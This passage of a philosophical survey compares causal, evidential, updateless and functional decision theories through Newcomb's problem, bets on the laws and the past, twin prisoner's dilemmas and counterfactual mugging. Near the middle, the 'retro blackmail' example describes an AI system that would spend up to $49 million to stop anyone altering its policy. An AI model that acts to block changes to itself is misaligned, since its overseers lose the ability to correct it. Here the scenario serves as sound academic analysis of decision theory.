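Dorr holds that if you had blinked, the whole past would have been very slightly different, but only in microscopic respects. Lewis doubted that such differences could stay small for long. Dorr replies that our best deterministic theories are continuous, so two histories will stay as close as we like for any finite time if they start close enough together. Small differences also grow quickly in chaotic systems such as brains, so we can expect some of these histories to diverge visibly from ours just in time for the blink. The contents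 of box B would be the same whichever choice the agent made, so an agent who reasons this way takes both boxes. In Ahmed's bet on the past, however, H would have been different if she had chosen differently, so she takes the modest bet.

The main evidence for this view comes from outside decision theory. In one example, Frank, a philosopher of physics, has spent his career defending a law L, which is true and deterministic. On Lewis's ordering, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a miracle would have occurred and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. That seems plainly false. Lewis's ordering would also let Frank console himself after any foolish act with the thought that his life's work would have been wrong if he had behaved sensibly.

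Dorr considers whether someone could tell the same story against his own view. Lavinia would have to devote her career to a claim about the early universe that, given the laws, entails that there is no glass on her lectern. Stating such a claim in the language of physics would require giving the positions of particles to a preposterous number of decimal places. She could instead claim that the early universe was in some state that would lead to there being no glass on her lectern, but then it is not so odd that a glass would have ruined her career. This difference between simple laws and a complicated past is a good reason to hold the laws fixed, and it does not depend on Newcomb's problem.

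Gallow holds both the laws and the past fixed, but in different causal models. One model has variables for the agent's bet, her winnings and whether a miracle occurs. Intervening on the bet changes her winnings without breaking any law. Another model has a variable for the initial conditions instead of the miracle, and intervening on the bet doesn't change them. For Gallow a counterfactual is true if some correct model supports it, so both "no law would have been violated" and "the initial conditions would have been the same" are true. But no correct model contains the bet, the miracle and the initial conditions together, because the variables in a correct model must be able to take any combination of values, and the laws and the initial conditions leave only one possible bet.

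Gallow has an independent reason for that restriction. Suppose a die lands on 5. If a model could treat "it landed high" and "it landed odd" as separate variables, we would have to say that the die would still have landed odd if it had not landed high, or that it would still have landed high if it had not landed odd. Neither sounds true. Gallow also recognizes the danger of tuning, remarking that anyone can write down a model on which Donald Trump would have lost the 2016 election if Gallow had not cut his toenails that day. He therefore sets conditions for a model to be correct, including that its equations must still hold in nearby possibilities where the causes take other values.

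This handles the bet on the laws and Gallow's own bet on the past, but Ahmed's bet on the past looks harder to handle. The agent's choice does not influence H, which is a past fact, so a model containing H would leave it unchanged, and the bold bet would again pay $9 more.

McNamara starts from the fact that different conversations hold different things fixed. When people discuss Frank's career, they want to know whether L is true, and they compare worlds that agree about that. In a decision, the relevant question is usually about the background facts that combine with the act to produce an outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in box B, so the contents stay fixed and the agent takes both boxes. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether L is true, so for an agent who is 95% confident in L, the bet on L is worth 95 cents and the bet against it is worth 5 cents.

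He adds that every answer to the question must be compatible with every option, and that no option may influence which answer is true. Joyce's shakedown example shows why influence matters. A man offers to "protect" your parked car for $10, and if you refuse he will smash the windshield, which costs $100 to repair. You should not hold the windshield's condition fixed when deciding whether to pay, because refusing would cause him to smash it. If you did hold it fixed, refusing would seem $10 better whether the windshield was smashed or not.

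Kment holds fixed every fact that the agent's decision does not affect. He tells her to assume, when she evaluates an act, that these facts leave that act possible. This amounts to following EDT if she thinks the facts determine what she will do, and CDT if she thinks they don't. If she is unsure, she averages the two assessments. An agent who is certain of determinism therefore takes the modest bet.

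Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the weights in the average are just her probabilities for being determined or not, and the predictor is 99% accurate on either assumption. One box is then worth $979,000 more than two if she is determined, and $1,000 less if she is not. So, surprisingly, she takes one box if she is more than about 0.1% confident that facts beyond her influence determine her act. Kment acknowledges that he disagrees with orthodox CDT about some Newcomb cases, and he rejects the dominance principle behind two-boxing. That counts against the suspicion that he has adjusted the theory only to preserve popular verdicts.

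### Bets on the past and the laws together

Critics can also construct bets whose outcome depends on the past and the laws jointly, and Kment uses one against Dorr's approach. The agent can raise her arm or not, and the payoffs depend on whether P is true. P is the proposition that the laws of nature, together with the state the universe was actually in yesterday at noon, entail that she does not raise her arm. Raising her arm pays $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Keeping it down pays $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false.

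P refers to yesterday's actual state, so its truth does not change when we suppose that yesterday was different. It could change only if the laws did, and Dorr holds those fixed. On the causal formula, raising her arm is therefore worth $9 more than keeping it down. But an agent who is certain of determinism knows that P is true exactly when she keeps her arm down, so she is sure to lose $1 if she raises it and gain $1 if she doesn't. Dorr's approach gives the right answer for Ahmed's bet but the wrong one for this bet, although the two differ mainly in how the proposition is worded.

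Gallow considers a bet on whether the universe began in condition c and there are no miracles. Since no correct model includes both facts along with the agent's choice, his theory doesn't determine what would have happened if she had chosen differently. He doesn't think this is a defect, because he finds it unclear whether the conjunction is outside her control. He gives the example of a coin that nobody tosses. You couldn't have ensured that it landed heads, or that it landed tails, but you could have ensured that it landed one way or the other by tossing it. The example does show that two facts can each be beyond your control while their conjunction is not. But it is a less convincing reason to have no opinion about the bet, since the agent is certain that the conjunction is true and that it makes one option pay $10 and the other $1.

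Brian Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) draws a more radical conclusion from such cases, arguing that counterfactual dependence can differ from causal influence and that choice should follow the counterfactuals. As McNamara reports, Hedden considers a bet on the proposition that the past and the laws together determine that you take the modest option. You can't causally influence the past or the laws, so a theory based only on causal influence recommends the bold option, even though you are then certain to lose. Hedden also objects to Lewis's and Brian Skyrms's versions of CDT, which use complete hypotheses about everything outside the agent's influence. Under determinism such a hypothesis can entail what she does, and then it assigns no value to her other options.

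McNamara doubts that CDT recommends the bold option here. On his own approach, the proposition cannot be held fixed, because if it is true you cannot take the bold option. That leaves only a certain gain of $1 to compare with a certain loss of $1. Gallow, in the paper cited in the first section, disputes the label and holds that counterfactual decision theory is a kind of CDT.

How Hedden and Dorr can answer Horgan matters more than the label. Orthodox causal theorists can say that the standard ordering is relevant because it tracks causal influence. Hedden can't say this if counterfactuals should guide choice even when they don't track causal influence. Dorr has the same difficulty because he accepts that the distant past counterfactually depends on what we do, although we don't cause it. Both can appeal instead to ordinary use of counterfactuals. That gives them a reason to reject an arbitrary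 ordering, but people also ordinarily use backtracking counterfactuals, as the second onlooker did about Fred.

### Elga's dilemma and Fusco's reply

A causal theorist might look for counterfactuals that support both the sensible bet on L and two-boxing. Elga proved, as mentioned in the previous section, that this will fail if a Newcomb problem depends on the same laws. Let H again be a past condition such that, given L, the agent raises her hand if H is true and keeps it down if H is false. She gets $1,000,000 if H is true, and an extra $1,000 if she keeps her hand down, so raising it corresponds to taking one box.

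Assume she still thinks L is 95% likely whichever act she supposes, as she must to bet on it sensibly. If she raises her hand and L is true, H must be true, so on that supposition H is at least 95% likely and raising her hand is worth at least $950,000. If she keeps her hand down and L is true, H must be false, so on that supposition H is at most 5% likely and keeping her hand down is worth at most $51,000. So she raises her hand, which is equivalent to taking one box. The argument requires only that, whichever act she supposes, she assigns no probability to worlds where L and H are both true and she keeps her hand down, or to worlds where L is true, H is false, and she raises it. It therefore doesn't depend on a theory of similarity.

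Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT by questioning a different assumption, that the agent brings the same initial probabilities to both of Elga's problems. Fusco treats the laws as a very accurate predictor of what the agent will do, and she draws on Skyrms's account of deliberation, in which an agent's probabilities for her own acts change as she deliberates. Those changes alter her beliefs about what the laws predicted, and so the expected utilities of her acts. If deliberation takes her to different probabilities in the two problems, Elga's proof no longer applies. This defense relies on changes in the agent's beliefs and leaves the meaning of "would" alone, so it isn't open to the charge of tuning counterfactuals.

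### Principle or fit

Ahmed makes that charge himself, calling it "unmotivated" and "arbitrary" to combine the causal formula with counterfactuals that let the past vary, because the result no longer fits the idea that agents should ignore whatever they can't influence. Dorr answers that nobody can follow that idea strictly under determinism. If the agent held fixed both the past and the laws, she would have only one possible act to evaluate. Every causal theorist therefore has to let something vary that the agent doesn't cause to vary, and Dorr can support his choice with the example of Frank's glass of water. I find this a persuasive defence against the charge of arbitrariness, although Kment's bet suggests that Dorr's choice is still wrong.

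McNamara is more exposed, because of how he treats Ahmed's bet on the past. Its original table asks whether H is true. But there is another way to describe the same payoffs, and Ahmed agrees that it is just as accurate:

| | L is true | H is true, L is false | H is false, L is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest bet | $1 | $1 | −$10 |
| Bold bet | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |

The bold bet is the better choice if the agent holds fixed the answer to the original question, but the modest bet is better if she holds fixed the column of this new table, since she is nearly certain that L is true. She can't hold both answers fixed, because H and L together rule out the bold bet. McNamara proposes that she merge the two questions into the finest question that is coarser than both, which here leaves nothing fixed. Every way of ranking her possible worlds by similarity is then admissible. Given the way he spreads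 probability over these rankings, the probability that an act would have an outcome equals the outcome's probability conditional on the act. So U equals V, and she takes the modest bet for the same reason as a follower of EDT.

The rule for merging questions is general, but there is little independent reason to use it here. McNamara has some sympathy for the view that CDT has no single answer in this case, and resists it mainly because he is so sure that the bold bet is irrational. That is close to choosing the counterfactuals for the verdict they give. Merging would also produce one-boxing if the agent could merge "how much is in the box?" with "is the predictor right?", since this too would leave nothing fixed. McNamara's condition about causal influence blocks that merger. He needs the condition anyway for the shakedown, so his verdict for two-boxing is better supported than his verdict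 for the modest bet.

### What the agent has already seen

None of these repairs produces updateless choice. In Sidney Morgenbesser's coin example, you decline a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. Most people agree that you would have won if you had accepted. McNamara and Gallow both count it as an advantage that their theories keep the result of the toss fixed, since your decision doesn't influence that result. By the same reasoning, Omega's coin in counterfactual mugging would still have landed tails if you paid, so you would only lose $100.

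With transparent boxes, the agent can see the million. Lewis's ordering keeps it in box B, and so does Dorr's, because a box full of money is not a microscopic detail. In Gallow's models, her act doesn't influence the box's contents. Horgan's ordering could allow box B to have been empty, but only if the predictor's accuracy may take priority over what the agent sees, and nothing in his argument about the opaque box requires that priority.

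McNamara and Kment sometimes reach EDT's verdicts, but they use the probabilities the agent has after looking. McNamara considers only worlds compatible with what the agent knows, so even when he holds nothing else fixed, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. He quotes Kment, who calls reflecting on worlds the agent knows are not actual "a form of wishful thinking that has no place in rational choice". An agent who leaves the $1,000 behind because she might have found box B empty is reflecting on such a world.

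## Intervening on the policy instead of the act

The smallest change to CDT that makes an agent leave the $1,000 behind is to have her intervene on her policy instead of her act, and rank policies using the probabilities she had before she looked. The intervention is still the ordinary causal one, which holds fixed everything that isn't downstream of the variable being set, so the meaning of "would" stays the same. The usual name for this theory is updateless CDT. Soares and Fallenstein describe it as a procedure in which the agent goes through every mapping from observations to acts, finds the one with the best causal consequences, and only then looks up which act it prescribes for what she has observed.

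### A variable for the policy

The causal graph of Newcomb's problem in the first section had a variable for the agent's predisposition, with arrows to her act and to the prediction. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) generalises this idea. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of the agent's act is her policy. An arrow runs from her policy to the prediction's mechanism, because the predictor bases the forecast on what the agent is like.

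Four theories differ in which variable they use and whether they set it or condition on it. E[U | …] is the expected utility given what follows the bar, and Obs = o means the agent has observed o.

EDT: E[U | Act = a, Obs = o]

CDT: E[U | do(Act = a), Obs = o]

Updateless EDT: E[U | Policy = π]

Updateless CDT: E[U | do(Policy = π)]

When the boxes are opaque, setting the policy to "one box" cuts any arrows into the policy and leaves the arrows out of it alone. One of these leads to the act, so the agent takes one box. The other leads through the predictor's mechanism to the prediction and the contents of box B, so box B is full with probability 0.99. This policy is worth $990,000, and the policy of taking both boxes is worth $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but here every step runs from cause to effect. Orthodox CDT sets the act, which is downstream of the policy, and so cuts the only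 connection between the act and the prediction.

With transparent boxes, an arrow also runs from the contents of box B to the act, because the agent looks before she chooses. Setting her policy to "leave the $1,000 if box B is full" makes a full box 99% likely, so the policy is worth $990,010, as calculated earlier. But as in counterfactual mugging, supposing a policy is not enough. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that she must also ignore the full box in front of her when she ranks policies.

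They also remark that it is hard to construct a sensible problem in which choosing a policy differs from choosing an act while the agent still conditions on what she has seen. For CDT, though, the original Newcomb problem seems to be one. The agent has seen nothing relevant that she could ignore, so choosing a policy instead of an act is enough to change CDT's recommendation from two boxes to one. The name "updateless" therefore describes only part of what the theory does.

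The policy variable also removes a puzzle about the transparent boxes. If the predictor forecast only the agent's actual choice, an agent with the policy "take one box only if the million is missing" would falsify every forecast. The philosopher Christopher Meacham rules out such policies by stipulation. MacDermott and colleagues instead make predictions depend on policies. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which the agent's policy determines whatever the agent ends up seeing.

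Counterfactual mugging works the same way. Omega's prediction depends causally on the policy, but the coin toss does not, so the probability of heads stays at one half whichever policy the agent supposes. The policy of paying therefore still has the value it had before the toss, $4,950. The formula has no term for the fact that Omega asks for payment only after tails.

### A string of acts is not enough

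All this depends on treating the policy as one variable upstream of the prediction. If a policy is just the collection of acts the agent would go on to perform, switching to policies changes nothing for a causal theorist. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider an agent who acts and observes repeatedly in an environment with a hidden state, such as the contents of box B, that is correlated with her acts. They prove that intervening on all her future acts gives the same probabilities for her next observation as intervening on her next act alone. Each intervention cuts the arrow between the hidden state and an act, so she learns nothing new about the hidden state even from a long series of them.

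Everitt and colleagues also show that CDT's advice depends on how the modeller draws the graph. If the modeller puts the contents of box B in the hidden state, CDT takes both boxes. If the modeller instead treats the contents as a chance event that follows the act, with a 99% chance of a million after taking one box and a 1% chance after taking two, CDT takes one box. Both models assign the same probability to every combination of act and payoff, so EDT gives the same advice in both. The paper leaves open what general principle should determine which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

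In Newcomb's problem, the second model clearly gets the causes wrong, because the predictor filled the box before the agent chose. But a modeller could not discover this from a record of acts and payoffs alone, because she would need to know how the predictor works.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a twin

MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories on three problems. Besides the two versions of Newcomb's problem, they use a prisoner's dilemma in which the other prisoner has the same source code as the agent. (They treat functional decision theory as a further theory, which replaces physical causation with a logical kind.)

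| | Opaque boxes | Transparent boxes | Twin's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Stay silent |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Confess |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Stay silent |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Confess |

Updateless EDT and updateless CDT agree about the boxes because the causes of the agent's policy affect her payoff only through that policy. Her expected payoff is therefore the same whether we condition on her having a policy or intervene to give it to her. In the twin's dilemma, the causes of her policy also affect her payoff through her twin's policy, so the two theories can disagree.

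Say that each prisoner serves 1 year if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves 10 years. The shared source code causes the agent's policy and, separately, her twin's. The agent knows that the two policies match, but neither causes the other. Let q be her probability that the twin stays silent. When she intervenes on her own policy, q stays where it is:

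Expected years if she stays silent: 1q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 9q

Expected years if she confesses: 0q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 5q

Confessing saves her 5 − 4q years, which is at least one year whatever q is. So under updateless CDT she and her twin both confess, and they serve 5 years each.

Suppose she intervenes one step further up, on the source code. If the code produces silence, both stay silent and she serves 1 year. If it produces confession, both confess and she serves 5, so silence is better by 4 years. Silence can still be better if the twin is not an exact copy. If the two prisoners make the same choice with probability m, whichever choice that is, she expects to serve 10 − 9m years by staying silent and 5m years by confessing, so silence is better when m exceeds about 0.71.

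Both calculations use the same graph and the same notion of intervention, but they intervene on different variables. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped that ordinary causal counterfactuals would leave nothing to tune, since a theorist who prefers silence can intervene on the policy, one arrow upstream of the act, and say that she is still following causes to their effects.

However, the causal theorist may have a reason for choosing one variable over another. Soares and Fallenstein describe a self-modifying program that knows it will soon be copied and made to play against its copy. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the program rewrite itself to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change. After the copying, CDT recommends against the same change, because each copy can now alter only itself. A causal theorist who wants the agent to treat the shared source code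 as a variable it can set at the later time too is asking it to suppose that it still controls the code of both copies, which it no longer does.

### Spohn's decision before the act

The same worry arises for updateless CDT, because the policy that the predictor examined is also in the past by the time the agent faces the boxes. Spohn, who had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, tries to show in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that a causal theorist can one-box anyway.

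Spohn separates an act from the decision that causes it. A decision, for him, is the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention, and it can have effects that the act doesn't. His best example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if by midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that would make you feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and if it finds it, you get the money whether or not you then drink. If you leave the decision until noon, you have no reason to drink. But if you decide before midnight, your decision causes the payment as well as the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few bad hours. So you decide to drink, and at noon you drink without reconsidering.

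Spohn adds three stories about smoking. In the true one, smoking causes cancer, so you shouldn't smoke. In the second, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, so abstaining would do you no good. In the third, the desire causes cancer by some route other than smoking, and Spohn says a rational person should not even have the desire, and so won't smoke.

He thinks Newcomb's problem is like the third story. If your decision influences the prediction, you should decide to take one box, and CDT gives the same answer because every arrow involved is an ordinary causal arrow. The philosopher Ellery Eells had drawn the graph differently, with an unknown earlier factor that influences both the decision and the prediction. In that case, once you know your own decision, your act gives you no further evidence about the prediction, and you should take both boxes.

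When Spohn leaves the decision out of the graph and looks only at acts and outcomes, he draws an arrow from the act to the prediction, although the prediction came first. He explains that the arrow is merely a trace of their common cause. He stipulates the arrow's direction, and the verdict depends on it. If the arrow followed the order of time, it would run from the prediction to the act, and an intervention on the act would cut it. Spohn has a fair reason for his choice, even though it looks like tuning. The side effects of a decision matter to whether you should make it, regardless of whether they come before or after the act. For example, if the desire to smoke gives you cancer, it makes no difference whether the cancer starts before the first cigarette.

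The weak point, as Spohn admits, is that people in Newcomb's problem usually hear about the boxes only when they are standing in front of them. He answers that you may have been "committed to one-box all along" and find this out when you deliberate. He compares this to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you held long before anyone asked you. This makes it credible that a predictor could detect something in you beforehand, but it also makes the decision less like one you still have to make. If deliberation only reveals a commitment, someone who finds that she was committed to taking both boxes cannot use Spohn's argument to get the million.

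For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider. This has some of the same effect as ignoring the observation in updateless CDT. But an agent who hears of Omega's game only after the coin has landed has no earlier decision to stick to, unless she was somehow already committed to paying. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also recommends taking one box but differs on which part of the model should produce that verdict. It adds non-causal knowledge to a causal model, whereas Spohn adds a variable for the decision.

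### A different act, a different program

Jessica Taylor's idea of policy-dependent source code places the counterfactual change earlier than Spohn does. Suppose a robot reads its own source code, program A, and then does X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X. Could it have done Y? There is no possible world in which A outputs Y on those observations, because what a fixed program outputs is a matter of logic.

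On Taylor's proposal, the counterfactual describes a world that could have existed. If the robot had done Y, it would have had a different policy, and so a different program, say B. It would then have read B instead of A when it looked at its code. This is a backtracking counterfactual, because the past would have to be different too. The programmers would have had to write B, and something must have led them to write it. Eventually the difference comes down to different initial conditions, different laws or a different random event.

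In the twin's dilemma, this proposal reverses the arrow between policy and source code. If the agent stayed silent, her program would be one that stays silent, and if we hold fixed that her twin has the same program, he would stay silent too. She gets the same result as intervening on the shared cause, but she only has to claim that the source code would have been different, not that she can control it.

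But much else might have been different as well. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always paid $10 while going right has paid $5. Its program has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to consider a world where someone gave it a program that goes right even after all that experience. Perhaps such programs exist mainly where going right tends to pay $100. The agent would then conclude that it should go right, even though going right pays only $5 here. The walker at the cliff edge in the second section risked the same mistake, because she would have been fearless if she had gone there.

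A defender of the proposal can answer that it is even stranger to suppose that a money-maximising program goes right for less money. She would sooner conclude that the program wasn't a maximiser. That may well be the more sensible conclusion about the program, but it doesn't show that what happens in that world should guide a choice in this one. To prevent the mistake, the theory needs a rule for which facts about payoffs stay fixed when the program changes. Taylor doesn't claim to have worked out the theory.

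### Does the predictor settle where to intervene?

We might be able to find the right variable to intervene on by looking at how the predictor works. Suppose two predictors are both right 99% of the time, but one has examined the agent's policy and the other has run a copy of the source code that later produced the policy. Updateless CDT takes one box with the first predictor, because her prediction is causally downstream of the policy. It takes both boxes with the second because her prediction isn't downstream of the policy, which is also why it confesses against a twin.

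This result is uncomfortable because the agent might not be able to tell which predictor she faces, and followers of the one-box policy get rich with either. In practice she will usually take one box. If r is her probability that the predictor examined the policy itself, the one-box policy is worth 980,000r − 1,000 more than the two-box policy, so it is better whenever r is above about 0.1%.

Updateless CDT does worse in other cases. In the "retro blackmail" problem of Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost a wealthy AI system $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. The virus would hurt him too, so he releases it only if he is confident that the system will pay. If he predicts this from the system's present policy, a system using updateless CDT refuses, and he doesn't release the virus. But if he predicts it from a copy of the system's original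 source code, the present policy has no influence on the prediction. If v is the probability that he releases the virus, a policy of paying costs $100v million and a policy of refusing costs $150v million, so the system pays. It would even spend as much as $49 million to stop someone from altering it to refuse, if it were certain that the researcher's copy would remain unaltered.

These bad results partly answer the tuning objection. Once a theorist has said that the agent intervenes on her policy, the theorist can't adjust the verdict at will. The verdict depends on how the predictor got her information, and a theorist who dislikes paying the blackmailer has to change the theory. MacDermott and colleagues even describe how one could discover the relevant facts by randomly assigning policies to agents similar to oneself, putting them in the problem, and recording what they earn.

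But orthodox CDT has a similar experiment, in which an outsider assigns acts at random and the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. In the opaque Newcomb problem, one-boxers would earn $979,000 more on average in the experiment on policies, while two-boxers would earn $1,000 more in the experiment on acts. Both findings are correct. The agent can learn from facts about the predictor what would result from each intervention, but not which experiment is relevant to her choice.

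Soares and Fallenstein point out that even orthodox CDT requires someone to decide which part of an agent's physical description to treat as the act variable, because a full description contains neurons or transistors but no single item called "the act". A policy is harder to locate than an act because it includes what the agent would do in response to observations she never makes.

### Policies for someone who already knows

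Orthodox CDT recommends adopting a policy whenever doing so still has good effects. Everitt and colleagues imagine a contract that costs $300,000 and makes the signer pay a further $2,000 if she takes both boxes. A follower of CDT signs if she can do so before the prediction. Taking the second box would then lose her $1,000, so the predictor foresees that she will leave it, and she ends up with about $700,000 instead of about $1,000. After the prediction, signing would only waste money, so she declines.

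Committing early to a policy can be advantageous because it causally influences other people's predictions, but this doesn't show that anyone should act on the same policy when it is too late for a commitment to have that influence. Anthony DiGiovanni makes this point in the comments on *responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game*.

Soares and Fallenstein have an argument that seems to avoid this reply. Someone who chooses policies can always choose to do whatever looks best after each observation, but the best policy can't always be imitated by someone who chooses acts after observing. The policy chooser therefore has more options and never does worse. This is correct if we measure how well she does by her expected utility before the observation. But the agent whom Omega asks for $100 can accept the argument and reply that paying has higher expected utility only under probabilities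 she no longer holds.

MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent who acts as she would have wanted to commit herself gets the benefits of commitment without any contract. This gives someone who expects to meet predictors a good reason to become such an agent, and it gives a designer a reason to build one. But if an agent never thought about it until she saw the million, the two-boxer can still reply that the greater wealth of people who leave the $1,000 gives her no reason to leave it. Schwarz endorses this reply.

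If she decides to rank policies from an earlier point of view, she has to choose which one. In Nesov's story, she learns about the game and the result of the toss together, so there was never a time when she knew of the bet and thought heads was 50% likely. She has to construct the beliefs of someone who knows the rules but not the result, and who assigns some probability to meeting No-mega instead. The formula for updateless CDT takes those probabilities as given, and they can't be worked out from how Omega makes its predictions.

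## Intervening on the output of the decision algorithm

A follower of updateless CDT takes both boxes if the predictor ran a copy of her source code, because nothing she can set causes what the copy did. Functional decision theory (FDT) avoids this by having her set the output of the mathematical function that she and the copy both compute, rather than anything physical. She asks what would happen if that output were different, and lets her act and the prediction change together. But if her function outputs "one box", there is no possible world in which it outputs "both boxes", so she has to imagine an impossible one to compare her options. A counterfactual with an impossible supposition is a *counterpossible*, and much of the argument about FDT concerns whether anyone can say which counterpossibles are true.

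### Three places to cut a graph

The 2009 forum essay *Decision theory*, mentioned in the second section, describes the choice in FDT of where an agent should cut one of Pearl's graphs to work out what "would" happen. She can cut it at her physical act, at her inner workings (such as the program in her head), or at the output of the abstract algorithm that the program carries out. The table applies each cut to cases from the previous section.

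| What she sets | Predictor examined her present program | Predictor ran a separate copy | Twin's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her act | Both boxes | Both boxes | Confess |
| Her inner workings | One box | Both boxes | Confess |
| Her algorithm's output | One box | One box | Stay silent |

The facts about the predictor are the same throughout each column, so what she does depends only on where she cuts the graph. Pearl's method lets her work out what follows from a cut but doesn't help her decide where to make it. Setting the algorithm's output also requires a node that ordinary causal graphs lack, because the output is not an event at any time or place.

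Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010) intervenes on the output of the agent's decision algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat his argument that predictors differ from other correlated things in a way that matters to choice. In the *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT and CDT both treat this as equivalent to Newcomb's problem, so on the standard analysis a follower of EDT takes one box and refrains from smoking, and a follower of CDT takes both boxes and smokes. A follower of CDT could be offered two binding contracts. One commits her to taking one box and takes effect before the prediction. The other commits her not to smoke and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would eagerly sign the first and reject the second, so the two problems differ by her own standards. Yudkowsky's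 explanation is that the predictor, unlike the lesion, works out what her algorithm will do.

This is a decent reason to treat predictors and lesions differently, and it doesn't assume that one-boxing is right. It is a weaker reason for cutting at the output in particular. A contract changes the agent's inner workings, and if the predictor ran a copy of her made last year, signing a contract today doesn't help her. So the argument from contracts supports the table's middle row at least as well as its last.

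The original timeless decision theory still had the agent condition on what she had seen. FDT drops that step as well, following the updateless approach that Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009.

### The formula and two worked cases

The earlier formula for CDT was E[U | do(Act = a), Obs = o]. A follower of FDT with beliefs P, graph G and observation o chooses the a that maximises

FDT: E[U | do(FDT(P, G, o) = a)]

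Here FDT(P, G, o) is a variable in the agent's own model that stands for what her decision function outputs given beliefs P, graph G and observation o. She can use this variable without knowing its value, just as she can write "6288 + 1048" before adding the numbers. She can therefore carry out the calculation even though it looks circular because it mentions its own output. Under CDT she conditions on the observation, whereas under FDT the observation only determines which variable she sets.

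The graph represents what Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if humans built one and aliens on the other side of the universe built the other. The dependence therefore doesn't require a common cause. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, her note depends on the sum too. Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had the scribe bought a green one.

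In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the output to the act and another to the prediction, which determines the contents of box B. Setting the output changes both the act and the prediction, so the expected values are the same as in updateless CDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The agent can foresee this reasoning, so she becomes nearly certain that box B is full. She still leaves the $1,000, because when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines her function giving a different output, in which case box B would probably have been empty.

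In the smoking lesion problem no arrow runs from the output to the lesion, so smoking wins. (Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is so confused that philosophers should drop it.)

With transparent boxes, the algorithm has two output variables, one for seeing box B full and one for seeing it empty. The prediction depends on the output for a full box and determines which of the two variables controls the act. If the agent sees the million, she sets the output for a full box. Leaving the $1,000 is then worth $990,010 and taking both boxes is worth $11,000, the same values as for the two policies in the first section.

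As with policies, intervening on the algorithm's output is not enough by itself, because an agent who also conditioned on the box being full would still take both boxes. In counterfactual mugging, paying is again worth $4,950, provided that P represents the agent's beliefs before she learned of the toss.

### Where the graph comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any logical sentence, true or false, and updates the agent's beliefs to fit it. They don't know how to define one, so they require a graph of subjunctive dependence as an input and apply Pearl's intervention to it. They acknowledge that "we do not yet have a satisfying account" of how to reason with counterpossibles in practice. Pearl worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for graphs of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call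 this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

They regard the difficulty as technical, and point out that mathematicians explore what follows if the twin prime conjecture is false, even though that supposition may well be a contradiction. But those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false, and are preparing for the possibility that it is. An agent who has already worked out that she will take one box must suppose the opposite of something she knows. That is closer to asking how elliptic curves would behave if Fermat's last theorem were false, another of their examples, and it is much less clear that mathematicians can answer questions like that. Their better point is that the agent needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, about how predictions of her would change, and the description of Newcomb's problem includes these.

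They also consider having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different function, which is at least possible. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the predictor examined the function she really uses. She would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the other one.

In comments on a critique of FDT, Demski suggested that the causal theorist is in the same position, because physics is mathematics and so physical counterfactuals are really mathematical ones. Another commenter answered that a physical system has well-defined causal counterfactuals, since one can change its state at a moment and let its laws determine what happens next. Demski then withdrew the argument. He also wondered whether a robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than to learn that the two run on separate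 computers. This idea is more promising, but even if the robot tends to infer such dependence, it still lacks a method for inferring it correctly.

The way Yudkowsky and Soares place FDT among its rivals gives the tuning objection some support. They cite a theorem of James Joyce that derives the maximising of expected utility from constraints on preference and belief, but leaves open how an agent should suppose that she performs an act. They call this a "free parameter" and present EDT, CDT and FDT as three ways to set it. They add that each setting has its own notion of dominance, so a two-boxer who appeals to dominance is merely restating CDT. That seems right, but it means that dominance can't support FDT either. They rely instead on how much utility each theory's followers achieve.

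### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He objects that Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if FDT were a view about what would happen if the agent performed an act, although the theory sometimes favours an act because of situations in which she never performs it. For example, it favours refusing to pay a blackmailer because he would not have sent the threat, in which case she has nothing to refuse. No reading of "if she refused" can pick out that situation, and no reading of "if she paid" can pick out the corresponding one in counterfactual mugging. So he advises them to drop all claims about what acts would bring about, and to talk only about what would be the case if FDT gave a certain output. On this formulation, FDT changes what the agent supposes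 but keeps the meaning of "would" in the causal formula.

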